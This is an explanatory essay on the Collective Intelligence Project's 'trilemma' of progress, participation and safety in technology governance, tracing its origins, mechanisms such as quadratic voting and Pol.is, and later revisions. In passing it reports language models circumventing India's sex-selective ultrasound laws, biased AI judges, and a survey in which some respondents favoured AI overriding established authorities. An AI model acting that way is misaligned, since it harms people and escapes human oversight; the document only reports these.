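# The Collective Intelligence Project's trilemma of progress, participation and safety

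## What the Collective Intelligence Project claimed

In early 2023 a new nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), claimed that the people who govern powerful technologies usually give up one of three goods: progress, participation or safety. It called this the "transformative technology trilemma". CIP's founders bet that better ways of making decisions together could achieve all three.

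The claim is about technology governance, which means deciding which technologies a society builds, who may build them and under what rules. Governments do some of this through law and companies through their choice of products, while investors do a good deal of it by choosing what to fund.

### The founders and their first money

Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang announced CIP on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. They invited the forum's readers to collaborate, said they expected "productive worldview disagreements" with them, and asked them to share the news by Monday 6 February. They published their founding whitepaper, which sets out the trilemma, the same day.

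According to CIP's team page, Siddarth had been a political economist in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Huang had been a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Huang told Hannah Scott, in *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, that the two of them had come to similar worries from different angles. Huang thought debates about AI left out its political economy, meaning how people pay for the technology and organise its development. Siddarth had worked on data cooperatives, whose members jointly control the data they produce, and wanted to apply similar mechanisms to transformative technology in general. TIME named only Siddarth and Huang as founders in 2024, and CIP's team page did not list Wang as of September 2026.

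CIP's first budget was small and came from a regrant by the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had gone bankrupt three months before the launch. Under the regranting scheme, outsiders picked the recipients and the fund paid. The founders told the forum that they were unsure whether they could spend the money. They were looking for $200,000 or more to get started. By 2024 CIP had revenue of $1.9 million, according to Lucido Data's *Collective Intelligence Project Inc*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits. On its funding page, CIP says that it is funded entirely by charitable donations and currently takes no money from commercial partnerships.

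### The terms

CIP's whitepaper calls a technology transformative if it is highly likely to change society significantly, and gives birth control, air travel and the Internet as examples. Such technologies affect vast numbers of people, but a small proportion of them, working in a few institutions and from a fairly narrow set of assumptions, tends to determine the outcomes, at least in the early stages. The founders want to close this gap between decision-makers and the people affected.

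CIP defines progress as "advancing technological capabilities", participation as "enabling public input and self-determination", and safety as "avoiding disproportionate risks". Progress in this sense concerns what technology can do, which may or may not leave people better off. Participation includes both public input and self-determination, but a company may ask the public for its opinion and still keep the decision to itself. CIP doesn't specify what a risk has to be disproportionate to. It could be the expected benefit, or the share of the benefit that reaches the people who bear the risk.

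Collective intelligence, the phrase in the organisation's name, refers to how a group sets its priorities and acts on them. The founders apply it to capitalist markets and nation-state democracy, and also to courts, standards bodies and the decision structures of universities and startups. Huang told Scott that researchers also use the term for work on bee colonies, human teams and crowd-sourced science. She took her own sense of it from DeepMind, where she and her colleagues thought of intelligence as behaviour that serves an agent's goals, with knowledge as only one part of it. In this sense, a group is intelligent when it is good at pursuing goals it has set for itself.

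CIP argues that inherited systems no longer cope. It says democratic institutions are too rigid to serve their own constituents or to coordinate in a global crisis, and markets reduce many different values to cost, profit or share price. As evidence, the founders point out that governments had made little progress in regulating social media platforms, which were decades old by then. They put pandemics, climate change, plutocracy and catastrophic risks from technology in the same class of problem.

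### Three failure modes

CIP writes in its whitepaper that camps have formed around technology, each assuming, openly or not, that people must accept significant trade-offs between progress, participation and safety. This leads to three "failure modes". In each, a camp prioritizes one good, sacrifices another for it and keeps the third at a basic level.

Supporters of "capitalist acceleration" sacrifice safety for progress. They trust free markets and the profit motive to advance technology, and they keep a basic kind of participation through consumer choice and investors' freedom to choose what to fund. Those with the resources to take risks do so. CIP imagines venture-funded startups racing to build biotechnology or artificial general intelligence (AI that would match or exceed people across most kinds of mental work), private geoengineering to offset climate change, or a takeoff of unregulated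 finance on blockchains. CIP grants that this path keeps decisions decentralised and funds advances such as CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. But a startup could also use CRISPR to edit pathogens, and this path has little regulation, auditing or provision of public goods to prevent that.

CIP's sharpest worry about this path concerns AI. A profit-seeking market already reduces many values to one number, and a reward-maximising AI system does something similar, so letting the market steer the AI could, in the founders' view, end in catastrophe. They state this in a single sentence and don't explain how it would happen. Participation also becomes thin on this path, because someone who neither buys the product nor invests in the company has no say, even though the edited pathogen would still reach them.

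"Authoritarian technocracy" sacrifices participation for safety while keeping basic progress. On the contents page of the PDF edition, the Collective Intelligence Project instead describes it as sacrificing participation for progress, which bears on whether the scheme is consistent. Its supporters believe that safety requires trusting only a few individuals, companies or states with advanced technology. They regard public participation as too dangerous, too slow, too hard to coordinate or likely to produce worse decisions. As the world grows more dangerous, control has to tighten, and those in control use new technology for mass monitoring at the expense of privacy, free speech and due process.

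CIP illustrates this camp with the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and the Chinese Communist Party's strict management of Covid. The hypothesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that technological development may give people a means of destroying civilisation, which CIP reads as a call for total global surveillance. CIP concedes that this camp takes risk seriously and that a pandemic response may be easier to coordinate from the centre. It objects that autocracy is unjust and that central planning fails, partly because of the economic calculation problem, in which planners who lack market prices cannot easily work out what to produce or for whom. It also warns of illegitimacy, which is a practical problem as well as a moral one because officials who impose a safety policy without consent may not be able to keep it. The Chinese government dramatically reversed its zero-Covid policy after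 public protests.

Under "shared stagnation", people give up progress for participation and keep basic safety. This camp dislikes technology and worries that technology's current course is worsening climate change, inequality and discrimination. Its members often want more direct democracy and local production, and they aim, openly or not, to hold back technological advances. Their tools range from regulation and antitrust law to degrowth and calls to stop investing in technology. CIP credits them with protecting privacy, spreading wealth and curbing harm, but faults them for neglecting things a society needs, such as nuclear power, public health and new medicines, and for underrating what only large-scale production or international bodies can do.

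This is the vaguest of the three descriptions. The only actor CIP cites is the European Union, whose recent policy it says tends this way. The EU is an odd fit for a camp that wants direct democracy and local control, because ministers, commissioners and members of a large parliament write its rules.

CIP has since revised the trilemma's three categories. Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* replaced the three paths with three types of people: "market-forward builders", "risk-averse technocrats" and "participation-centered democrats". In CIP's *Building the Field of Democratic AI*, the camps became developers focused on progress, regulators focused on safety, and civil society groups focused on participation. This version drops the harsh labels, which makes the scheme easier for the people in it to accept. It also associates regulators with safety, whereas the whitepaper presented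 regulation as a tool of the participation camp, with the EU as the example. Anyone who wants to test the trilemma against actual governments first has to decide which version to use.

### The fourth path

CIP's remedy is a "fourth path", a variety of decision-making systems that together serve progress, participation and safety. To find it, the founders propose research and development on governance, in which they would design procedures, try them in real settings and improve them. The procedures have to identify possible actions, choose among them and carry them out, while letting people revise what they mean by a good outcome. CIP pictures the possible interventions as a "CI stack" that runs from funding a technology to governing it.

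Value elicitation, which comes first, means finding out and combining what groups of people believe, want and value, including where they disagree. CIP argues that national elections do this crudely and give little guidance to anyone deciding how to deploy a particular technology. The whitepaper lists many better instruments. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and the cost of votes on a question is the square of their number, so one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. People can show that they care a lot about a question, but each extra vote on it costs more than the last. Under liquid democracy, a voter may vote directly or hand the vote to someone they trust. Pol.is is an online tool in which participants write short statements and vote on one another's. CIP cites its use in Taiwan, where civic technologists used it to find statements with broad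 agreement and built legislation on them.

Quadratic funding applies the same arithmetic to money. A project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual donations:

$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

Under quadratic funding, a project that receives one dollar each from a hundred people gets $10,000, with a matching fund making up the difference, while a project that receives $100 from one person gets no match. The rule favours projects that many people want over those that a few rich people want, and the funding platform Gitcoin already used it to pay for public goods. CIP also mentions prediction markets, citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, and language software that finds comments on which opposing groups agree. More boldly, it suggests that organisations might elect their boards democratically or replace a board member with a collective decision procedure.

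CIP listed four initial projects for this half. It would run a citizens' assembly on how to align AI systems with a group's values, starting with decisions about deploying language models. TIME reported that CIP later ran an exercise of this kind with the AI company Anthropic. It would also test language models in public deliberation with SpeakEasy (Narwhal in the PDF edition), a new discussion platform co-founded by The Atlantic and the Emerson Collective. It would support similar efforts, including Pol.is, RadicalXChange (a group that promotes quadratic voting and similar mechanisms) and New Public, which works on healthier online public spaces. Finally, it would experiment with liquid democracy in recommender systems, the software that decides which posts a user sees, beginning with content moderation.

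The other half is remaking technology institutions, because knowing what people want is useless if nobody has the power or incentive to act on it. CIP calls the venture-funded startup the "default container" for new technology. It thinks this structure suits companies with few physical assets, fast growth and low accountability, but is dangerous for infrastructure on which a society depends or as a way of sharing out the enormous returns that AI might bring. The founders wanted to develop a range of alternatives, building on cooperatives; benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public good against profit; trusts that hold a company for a stated purpose; and "decentralized autonomous organizations", whose members vote through software on a blockchain. They hoped to see several such structures in use within 18 months, by the summer of 2024.

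CIP's flagship project was to be the "CI Corporation", a company model that caps what investors can earn, along with the legal and licensing work and the funders it would need. CIP also planned an academic workshop with the Cooperative AI Foundation on whether AI could help design better human institutions. It was working with the office of Sara Jacobs, a member of the US Congress, on how to govern generative AI models, given that developers train them on material the public produced collectively. Its fourth project was a set of proposals for democratic financing, with tools such as vouchers, bounties and public matching funds.

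### What kind of claim it is

In economics, a trilemma usually means a set of three goals of which a government can reach only two, and the economist who proposes one explains why the third must be given up. CIP offers no such explanation. Its founders assert in the whitepaper that camps *assume* large trade-offs between progress, participation and safety, and that this assumption leads to bad governance. They accept that some trade-offs will be unavoidable. In those cases, they want people to choose based on material outcomes and the best available information, including information about what the public prefers, rather than on preconceptions.

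Siddarth also accepts that the goods can conflict. She writes that collective flourishing needs all three, and in the same essay she calls for the public to judge difficult trade-offs, "for example between safety and innovation". The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* has a more ambitious goal, which is to make sure that the three goods "don't have to trade off".

The two versions of the claim need different evidence. If CIP means that the camps exaggerate the conflict, a few cases in which a supposed trade-off failed to appear would give it some support. If it means that good institutions can make the conflict disappear, it needs to show institutions that delivered all three goods together, preferably more than once. The whitepaper contains no such case. Taiwan's use of Pol.is comes closest, but CIP cites it for finding agreement and does not argue that it made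 technology safer or faster to develop.

CIP also doesn't document the assumption it attributes to the camps. It names a hypothesis, a ruling party and a direction in EU policy, but it quotes nobody who says that safety requires sacrificing participation or that participation requires sacrificing progress. Readers therefore can't tell how many people hold these views and how many simply prioritize one goal over the others. The founders were more open about the limits of their remedy. They acknowledged that many of the mechanisms they favoured existed mainly in theory, without data on how well they work in different settings, and told the forum's readers that CIP would prioritize pilots over papers.

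## Where the argument came from

The whitepaper has no list of references, but much of it can be traced to what the project's founders wrote and said before 2023. Siddarth's record is the longest. In the few years before the launch, she wrote about Taiwan's online consultations, data cooperatives and the direction of AI research, and the whitepaper includes ideas from all three.

### The case against AI that replaces people

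The most ambitious of these works is the manifesto *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu et al., 2021), whose seven authors included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. It attacked "actually existing AI", a name modelled on "actually existing socialism" that referred to AI as the richest laboratories were funding it. It attributed three commitments to those laboratories: machines should outperform humans, machines should work without human help, and a small group of engineers should direct the money and the decisions.

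They argued that the last commitment follows from the other two. If a laboratory measures success by what a machine can do alone, any reliance on people counts against the achievement, so capital goes into the machine and few people control it. Their example was Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which they linked to the language model GPT-3 and a staff of about 150. They estimated that this was roughly as much capital per employee as Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had in 1975.

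The economic objection is that a machine about as good as a person at a task mostly replaces that person and adds little output, whereas a machine that does what people do badly makes them more productive. They praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of the second kind. They also cited an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality since the 1970s. But they conceded that this industrial automation didn't use the tools people now call AI, so applying the estimate to language models is a forecast.

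Siddarth and her co-authors based their safety objection on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise hard for it. They thought autonomous systems with broad goals were especially prone to this, and that limited systems embedded in human institutions had less room to go wrong.

They proposed replacing this vision with "digital plurality", meaning many cooperating approaches to technology. Its three commitments are that technology should complement people, that the public should help set technology's goals, and that different projects should build on one another. They counted Wikipedia and the personal computer as successes of this tradition and traced it to Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated windows and the mouse in 1968. They admitted that they had no empirical measure of what these approaches achieve together.

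The manifesto describes a single opponent as unproductive, dangerous and undemocratic, so it presents no trilemma. Its pluralist alternative would presumably do better on all three counts. CIP's later hope for a "fourth path" is already visible here, though the whitepaper has three rival camps instead of one.

The attitude to safety changed more. In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues grouped AI safety researchers with others who accept autonomous AI and try to contain it, and compared such efforts to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. Two years later, CIP made safety one of the three goods in its trilemma and sought collaborators among effective altruists, many of whom support AI safety research.

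### The iWORD talk

The whitepaper doesn't cite the manifesto, but Siddarth connected the two in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, a talk at a conference on democracy organised by the security expert Bruce Schneier. She introduced CIP's programme, sorted the work into three layers, and repeated the phrase "actually existing AI", presenting it as hers and her co-authors'.

The bottom layer is the technology. People produced the books, forum posts and code that developers use to train AI models, so Siddarth wanted systems built for collaboration and forms of ownership that would return some of the benefit to those people. The middle layer is governance, where she proposed public deliberation, outside audits and limits on investors' returns. She mentioned a kidney-matching algorithm whose designers had consulted widely over ten years, and she concluded that most decisions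 need a quicker process. The top layer is social power, which includes who funds AI and what they expect in return.

She also responded to a worry common among AI safety researchers, that nobody can align a superintelligent system with "human values" because nobody knows what those are. She said that legal codes, contracts, elections and markets already exist to settle conflicts over values, and do so piecemeal, without a single formula for what humanity wants. Value elicitation, the first half of CIP's programme, extends this idea. Her argument is a fair reply to the claim that the problem is new. Whether a developer can get a machine to act on whatever values people settle on is a separate, technical problem, which she did not address in the talk.

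Siddarth ended by calling for experiments with new institutions and for coalitions strong enough to stand up to capital and monopoly. The whitepaper kept the call for experiments almost unchanged but mostly dropped the call for coalitions, and none of CIP's eight initial projects aimed to build one.

### Data cooperatives, matching funds and Taiwan

The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in its whitepaper that its planned company model built on the founders' past work on "data intermediary institutions", along with decentralised governance, internet standards and consortia for preventing pandemics.

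A data cooperative is such an intermediary. In *Co-owning the Future with Data Cooperatives @ Stanford HAI*, a talk at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Siddarth started by observing that data rarely belongs to one person. If two people exchange emails, neither clearly owns the exchange. If parents send their DNA to a testing company, the company learns a good deal about their son, even if he refused to send his own. She also said that one person's Facebook data is worth only about seven cents, while everyone's together is worth tens of billions of dollars, so a person bargaining alone has no leverage.

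Siddarth's solution was to put member-run cooperatives between people and platforms, each with a legal duty to act in its members' interests. They could lease members' data for short periods but never sell it, so members could change their minds. Some cooperatives would guard privacy and others would seek payment, and people could join several. Siddarth thought this would need a regulator modelled on a labour relations board, and a rule that companies using the data could not run the cooperatives.

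Such a cooperative already combines the two parts of the whitepaper on a small scale, because it finds out what its members want and has the bargaining power to act on it.

Siddarth also brought the idea of public-goods funding to CIP. Huang told Scott that Siddarth had worked on quadratic funding, a matching formula that favours projects with many small donors, before they founded CIP. Weyl devised the formula with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economist Zoë Hitzig. At iWORD, Siddarth suggested opening such matching funds to for-profit companies and attaching governance rights to the money, so that the public would have a say in what startups build.

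Taiwan provided the working example. In *Taiwan*, a paper for Weyl's RadicalXChange foundation, Siddarth described how two consultation platforms there, vTaiwan and Join, use Polis (also written Pol.is). Participants vote on one another's statements but cannot reply to them, which leaves little room for abuse. The software treats each statement as a dimension and each participant as a point whose position depends on their votes. Principal component analysis reduces the dimensions to the few along which participants differ most, and a clustering algorithm then groups people who voted alike. Taiwan's versions score statements higher when they win support across the groups than when only one group likes them, however large that group is.

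Siddarth reported 10.5 million active visitors in Taiwan's population of 24 million, and decisive government action on 80 percent of the issues discussed, including rules for Uber and Airbnb. She went further than CIP later did in its whitepaper, crediting Taiwan's participatory digital systems with helping to keep Covid deaths to seven by the time she wrote, and pointing out that the economy was growing quickly. Her account includes participation, safety and something like progress. But Taiwan also had universal healthcare, as she noted, and the border controls of an island, so it is hard to say how much the digital tools contributed.

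The participation figures also need care. According to the 2021 manifesto, "more than half" of citizens participated in the two platforms, but 10.5 million is about 44 percent of the population, and a visitor to a website has not necessarily voted on anything. An activist in Taiwan told The Diplomat, for *Can Taiwan Provide the Alternative to Digital Authoritarianism* (2021), that most people there did not know what digital democracy was. Robbins warned in *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"* that stories about impressive technology can leave citizens feeling that they lack the expertise to have a voice.

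According to New_ Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese minister who had promoted these tools, was to join CIP as a senior research fellow after leaving office.

### The argument against planners

CIP uses the economic calculation problem to argue against authoritarian technocracy, but does not name the economists behind it. Ludwig von Mises set out the problem in 1920. A state that owns every factory has no market for machines, land or steel, and so no prices for them. Its planners may know how to build a railway, but they cannot tell whether the steel would be more useful elsewhere.

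Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts planners need are scattered among millions of people, often as local knowledge that soon goes out of date. When the price of tin rises, its users economise even if they don't know why tin has become scarce, so no central office has to collect the information.

Siddarth and her co-authors had used this history against a different target in 2021. They noted that Soviet planners in practice left many decisions to people on the ground, because the centre lacked the information to make them. They then rewrote OpenAI's mission statement, replacing artificial general intelligence with "universal central planning". In the whitepaper, CIP puts startups racing to build the same technology in the free-market camp and accuses the technocrats of central planning. The two classifications can be reconciled, since a private company can plan centrally inside a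 market, but CIP doesn't say why it reclassified the laboratories.

Hayek thought prices solved the problem of scattered knowledge. CIP in effect accepts his account of the problem but complains that prices flatten people's values into one number, so it wants other channels, such as votes and deliberation, to carry what prices leave out. But a price carries information because somebody pays it, while clicking "agree" on Polis costs nothing. Quadratic voting partly addresses this by making each extra vote cost more than the last.

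Hayek's argument also works better against some kinds of central control than others. A government needs an enormous amount of knowledge to direct the whole course of technology, but it needs much less to ban a few dangerous experiments, and it can do that without prices. The technocrats who worry about catastrophe, such as readers of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, could accept everything Hayek wrote about steel and tin and still want the ban.

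Siddarth has kept using the argument about scattered knowledge. In a later talk, summarized in *AI + Democracy* (Siddarth, 2025), Siddarth cites language models that circumvented India's laws on sex-selective ultrasound as a failure that central governance of AI is badly placed to catch.

### Differential technological development

In *Launching the Collective Intelligence Project*, Siddarth, Huang and Wang called the trilemma "a useful companion" to differential technological development, without explaining why. Bostrom proposed this idea in 2002. He argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters, so society should slow down dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of others. A world that gets fast vaccine production before cheap tools for engineering pathogens is safer than one that gets them in the reverse order, even if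 both end up with the same technologies.

Bostrom's principle of differential development and CIP's trilemma are both alternatives to a simple choice between going faster and going slower. Differential development is about which technologies should come first, while the trilemma is about how people decide. CIP's notion of progress doesn't rank technologies. Bostrom's principle requires a ranking but gives the public no particular role in drawing it up, so a few well-informed philanthropists could follow it by funding vaccines without consulting anyone else.

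Differential development might resolve the conflict between progress and safety, but it leaves out participation. The public might also disagree with it, for instance by wanting a popular but risky technology sooner. If it were combined with public participation, experts would advise on which technologies protect people, and the public would weigh that advice against its other aims. CIP's launch announcement doesn't propose this combination.

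### Likenesses without a paper trail

A year before CIP, Weyl had also divided the politics of technology into three camps. In *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century* (2022), he took his categories from the strategy game *Civilization VI*: corporate libertarians, who trust markets and founders; synthetic technocrats, who expect artificial general intelligence and want experts to manage it; and digital democrats, who want many self-governing communities. The first two look much like CIP's accelerationists and technocrats. Siddarth had worked with Weyl at both Microsoft and RadicalXChange, and at iWORD she credited "Glen and others" with stressing pluralism, but neither she nor CIP says that the camps came from him. An important difference is that Weyl favoured the digital democrats, whereas in CIP's scheme the camp that prizes participation fails too.

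The word "trilemma" has a longer history, and the best-known case is the impossible trinity of international economics, which grew out of work by Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming in the early 1960s. A country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest-rate policy all at once. Where capital moves freely, investors shift their money until returns match, so that approximately

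$$i = i^* + \Delta e$$

where $i$ is the domestic interest rate, $i^*$ is the foreign one and $\Delta e$ is the rate at which investors expect the domestic currency to lose value. If they believe in the fixed exchange rate, $\Delta e$ is zero and the two interest rates have to be equal. A central bank that cuts its rate anyway will see money leave the country, and must spend its foreign reserves defending the currency until it reverses the cut, abandons the fixed rate or restricts capital.

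Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, proposed a political version in 2000. He argued that a country cannot combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics. Full integration requires countries to share rules. If national governments adopt those rules whatever their voters want, they weaken democracy, and if voters make the rules together at a global level, countries lose sovereignty. Keeping both democracy and sovereignty means limiting integration, as the Bretton Woods system did after the Second World War. Like CIP's trilemma, Rodrik's includes public self-government among its three goals, and each pair of goals describes a recognisable regime. But he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, advising countries to accept less globalisation rather than look for an arrangement that delivers all three.

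The blockchain trilemma is a closer parallel. Buterin popularised it as the problem of designing a shared digital ledger that is decentralised, secure and able to handle many transactions. If every computer in the network checks every transaction, the ledger is decentralised and secure, but it can go no faster than an ordinary computer. Requiring powerful computers speeds it up but shuts out most people. Splitting the work among small groups of computers also speeds it up, but an attacker then has to corrupt only one group. Buterin claimed only that simple designs force this choice, and he hoped that cleverer ones, such as assigning computers to groups at random, would escape it. CIP similarly argues that inherited institutions force its trilemma and that better ones could escape it.

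The founders knew Buterin's Ethereum community well, since Gitcoin, their example of quadratic funding in practice, developed around it. His influence is therefore plausible, but CIP names none of the three older trilemmas in its whitepaper, and no source shows that it borrowed from them.

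## CIP's case that all three goals can be met

CIP has never set out its argument step by step. Its parts appear in the whitepaper, CIP's March 2024 roadmap and Siddarth's talks, and other researchers have argued for some of them more fully than CIP did. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows. People who live with a technology know things about its effects that developers and regulators don't. Markets and elections pick up little of this knowledge, but online deliberation and language models now make it much cheaper to collect. Decisions that use it will be safer, and the public will be more willing to accept them, which gives developers the consent they need to keep building.

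If every step holds, participation helps to produce the other two goods, and nobody has to choose between them.

### What the public knows

In her 2025 talk on AI and democracy, Siddarth said the job of democratic institutions is to reconcile people's conflicting values, bring in information from many places, and constrain concentrated power. The case for consulting the public is strongest on values, because only people themselves can report what they want. When CIP asked people in seventy countries about relationships between humans and AI, religious participants were far more opposed than others, and attitudes differed greatly between countries. An expert panel could not have learned this by studying the technology. Siddarth proposed letting different places set different policies.

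Public input is harder to defend on questions of fact, since the public can be wrong, but developers can be wrong too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, argues that many different groups hold critical information about AI's risks, and that their input reveals failures developers have missed. It counts incident reports as input, so people can contribute without attending an assembly.

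Some simple statistics, which CIP doesn't use, show how much a crowd can add. Suppose $n$ people estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Their errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the group's average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes but $\rho\sigma^2$ remains, because averaging doesn't cancel mistakes that people share. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 and the correlation is 0.2, going from ten people to a thousand only cuts the variance from 0.28 to about 0.20. Ten people with a correlation of 0.1 have a lower variance than that, 0.19. So a consultation often gains more from people with different experiences than from more people, which supports CIP's plan to run its assemblies in more countries and languages.

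The same formula suggests that public knowledge is limited when nobody has met a risk before, because everyone may make the same mistake about it. A farmer can report that a chatbot gives bad advice about pests, but she can't learn from farming whether an unreleased model could help someone engineer a pathogen.

### Cheaper ways to collect it

The whitepaper blames markets and elections for leaving knowledge uncollected. The Collective Intelligence Project's roadmap adds that complex decisions tend to get less detailed participation. A national vote reaches everyone but gathers little from each person, while a citizens' assembly can spend weeks on a difficult question but has room for only a few people. According to the roadmap, this problem persists because better democratic methods are a public good. People benefit from them whether or not they paid, so private funders supply too few.

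The whitepaper explains only how markets and elected governments fail. It leaves out courts, regulators, journalists, trade unions and academics, who also collect knowledge about what technology does to people. A new channel for this knowledge is worth creating if it adds to what all the existing ones provide, and that is harder to show than the fact that elections are a crude way to collect it.

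CIP expects language models to help by translating between languages and between technical and ordinary vocabulary, facilitating discussions and finding points of agreement. Researchers reached a similar view in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (2024). They had used a method called Smarter Crowdsourcing to help public institutions solve problems with outside expertise, and thought generative AI could make the method faster and more effective.

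These tools make it easier to read a thousand answers, but people still have to think about the question. Siddarth acknowledged in 2025 that people "don't love participating in stuff", so she wants systems that the public can check with little effort. She also proposed personal AI agents that would choose and negotiate on people's behalf. CIP had warned in its roadmap that any delegation could take away people's agency and that AI was prone to bias and to making things up.

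Summaries carry a similar risk. CIP reported in 2025 that language models used as judges are individually fragile and often biased. If a summarising model has the same faults, it could misreport what the public said, and few participants would read enough of the original comments to notice. OpenAI, which hosted Siddarth and Huang in 2023 to discuss public input, also called the practical challenges of gathering input, combining it and turning it into outcomes "considerable" in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

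### From better decisions to safety and progress

The idea that better collective decisions reduce risk is older than CIP. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) argues that preventing nuclear war, pandemics and disasters from misaligned AI depends on how well human groups perform. It compares collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's balancing pole, which helps against any disturbance. It also argues that "coordination" is too narrow a name for the problem, because groups have to process information spread among their members as well as act together.

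This supports any competent group, including a well-run expert agency that never consults the public, so it isn't enough to justify public involvement. The Columbia contributors argue that institutions' incentives often conflict with safety, so outsiders have to hold them to account. They add that people are more likely to trust safety decisions in which they had a meaningful part.

Trust connects safety to progress, and Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They argue that, in several critical areas, a democratic process would cost a company much less than rushed compliance with new regulation, a forced break-up under antitrust law, or the fall in its market value if the public stopped trusting it. They also suggest that public processes could ease a race between developers, for instance by helping each developer signal that it means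 no harm. The cost comparison should persuade a company that expects a scandal, but a company that expects to escape both regulation and blame has less reason to accept it.

One weak point in CIP's case is that somebody has to act on what the public decides. Siddarth conceded in her 2025 talk that public input does little to constrain power, since CIP's projects were all voluntary.

The public might also say no. Consultation is supposed to secure the consent developers need, but it isn't worth much if it can't end in refusal. If people refuse, participation has worked but progress has stopped, at least in the whitepaper's sense. CIP could reply that a technology nobody wants isn't progress, which would be a reasonable definition but not the one the whitepaper uses.

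People might also use their say to hand decisions over to AI. CIP's Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations, involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries in 2025. Of those asked, 58 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, and 28 percent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

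### How the claim changed

In the whitepaper, CIP claimed only that rival camps assumed large trade-offs. Its website already went a little further, stating that "Collective flourishing requires all three", according to MyHub's *The Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), a saved note dated 16 February. This is a claim about what a good society needs, and a pessimist could agree with it while doubting that any society will achieve all three.

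By its March 2024 roadmap, CIP aimed to ensure that progress, participation and safety didn't have to trade off against each other. In it, CIP also wrote that it is hard to improve collective intelligence as fast as developers are improving AI. Its goal therefore depends on improving collective intelligence at least as quickly as AI, even though AI developers have far more money.

Siddarth made the strongest claim in her 2024 TED talk, *How AI and Democracy Can Fix Each Other*. She said it was impossible to have any one of progress, safety or democratic participation without the other two. Settling for two of the three, she said, would bring centralised control or chaos: "Either a few people get to decide or no one does."

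Taken literally, this claim is easy to refute, since the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit without giving its citizens a say. It is also hard to reconcile with her warning about settling for two goals, which assumes that a society can have two. Perhaps she meant that a society can't keep two for long without the third, because unaccountable rulers end up misusing technology and unsafe technology provokes a disaster or a backlash. That is more plausible, but nobody can test it without first deciding how long the collapse may take.

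Control and chaos also don't cover every case in CIP's own scheme. A town that votes to ban a risky technology has participation and safety without progress, which CIP called stagnation in 2023. Because the majority decided, this is neither rule by a few nor rule by no one.

CIP's emphasis shifted after the talk. In its *2024 Annual Report*, CIP called the state of AI progress "exciting" but was concerned with whether the coming economic change would benefit the many or empower the few. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, lists the main dangers as concentrated power, lost democratic freedom and the erosion of pluralism. It describes CIP's work as building "democratic infrastructure", meaning public consultations and model evaluations that AI companies and governments can use. The review does not mention the trilemma, and it treats progress mostly as a problem because AI systems are advancing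 faster than anyone's ability to govern them.

In early 2026, CIP used the same language in its profile on Mozilla Data Collective, a site for sharing data. It still has the whitepaper on its website, so it hasn't renounced the trilemma, but it no longer introduces itself that way.

The new emphasis partly removes the conflict between participation and safety by definition. If concentrated power is itself a danger, giving people a say makes them safer. But the conflict returns as one between two dangers, because restricting a model that can design pathogens to a few people makes misuse less likely and concentrated power more likely. Someone still has to weigh the two. Siddarth seems to accept something like this. She was much more cautious in 2025 than in her TED talk, saying that concentrated power can be very efficient and make decisions quickly, so constraining it may slow decisions down.

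The whitepaper's version is the easiest of these to defend, since some people would exaggerate the trade-offs even if most trade-offs were real. The roadmap's version is harder to defend, but CIP could blame any number of failures on bad design.

In All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, Siddarth said that her field needed to prove repeatedly that collective intelligence "produces better outcomes than closed development". Researchers could test this by comparing similar AI systems built with and without public input, and the results could go against CIP. They would have to measure safety, capability and public influence separately, because a system that was safer but took twice as long to build might count as a better outcome overall while still trading progress for safety.

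CIP's own target for 2027 is easier to check. CIP wants several governments and AI companies to use its consultations and evaluations when they release, buy or oversee models. But this would measure adoption of CIP's tools, which governments and companies might use for reasons unrelated to progress, participation or safety.

### Allies with different reasons

Several thinkers close to CIP also believe societies can have advanced technology without giving up safety or self-government, though they disagree about why.

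Weyl and Audrey Tang, in their book *Plurality* (2024), argue for technology that helps people collaborate across social differences. They use an idea from economics, the production possibilities frontier, which is a curve showing the most an economy can make of one good for each amount of another. In their version, the trade-off is between collaborating deeply with a few similar people and collaborating shallowly with a great variety of strangers. They think this trade-off exists at any given moment, but that better tools can make it less severe by pushing the whole curve outwards. CIP's hopes for language models in its roadmap rest on the same idea.

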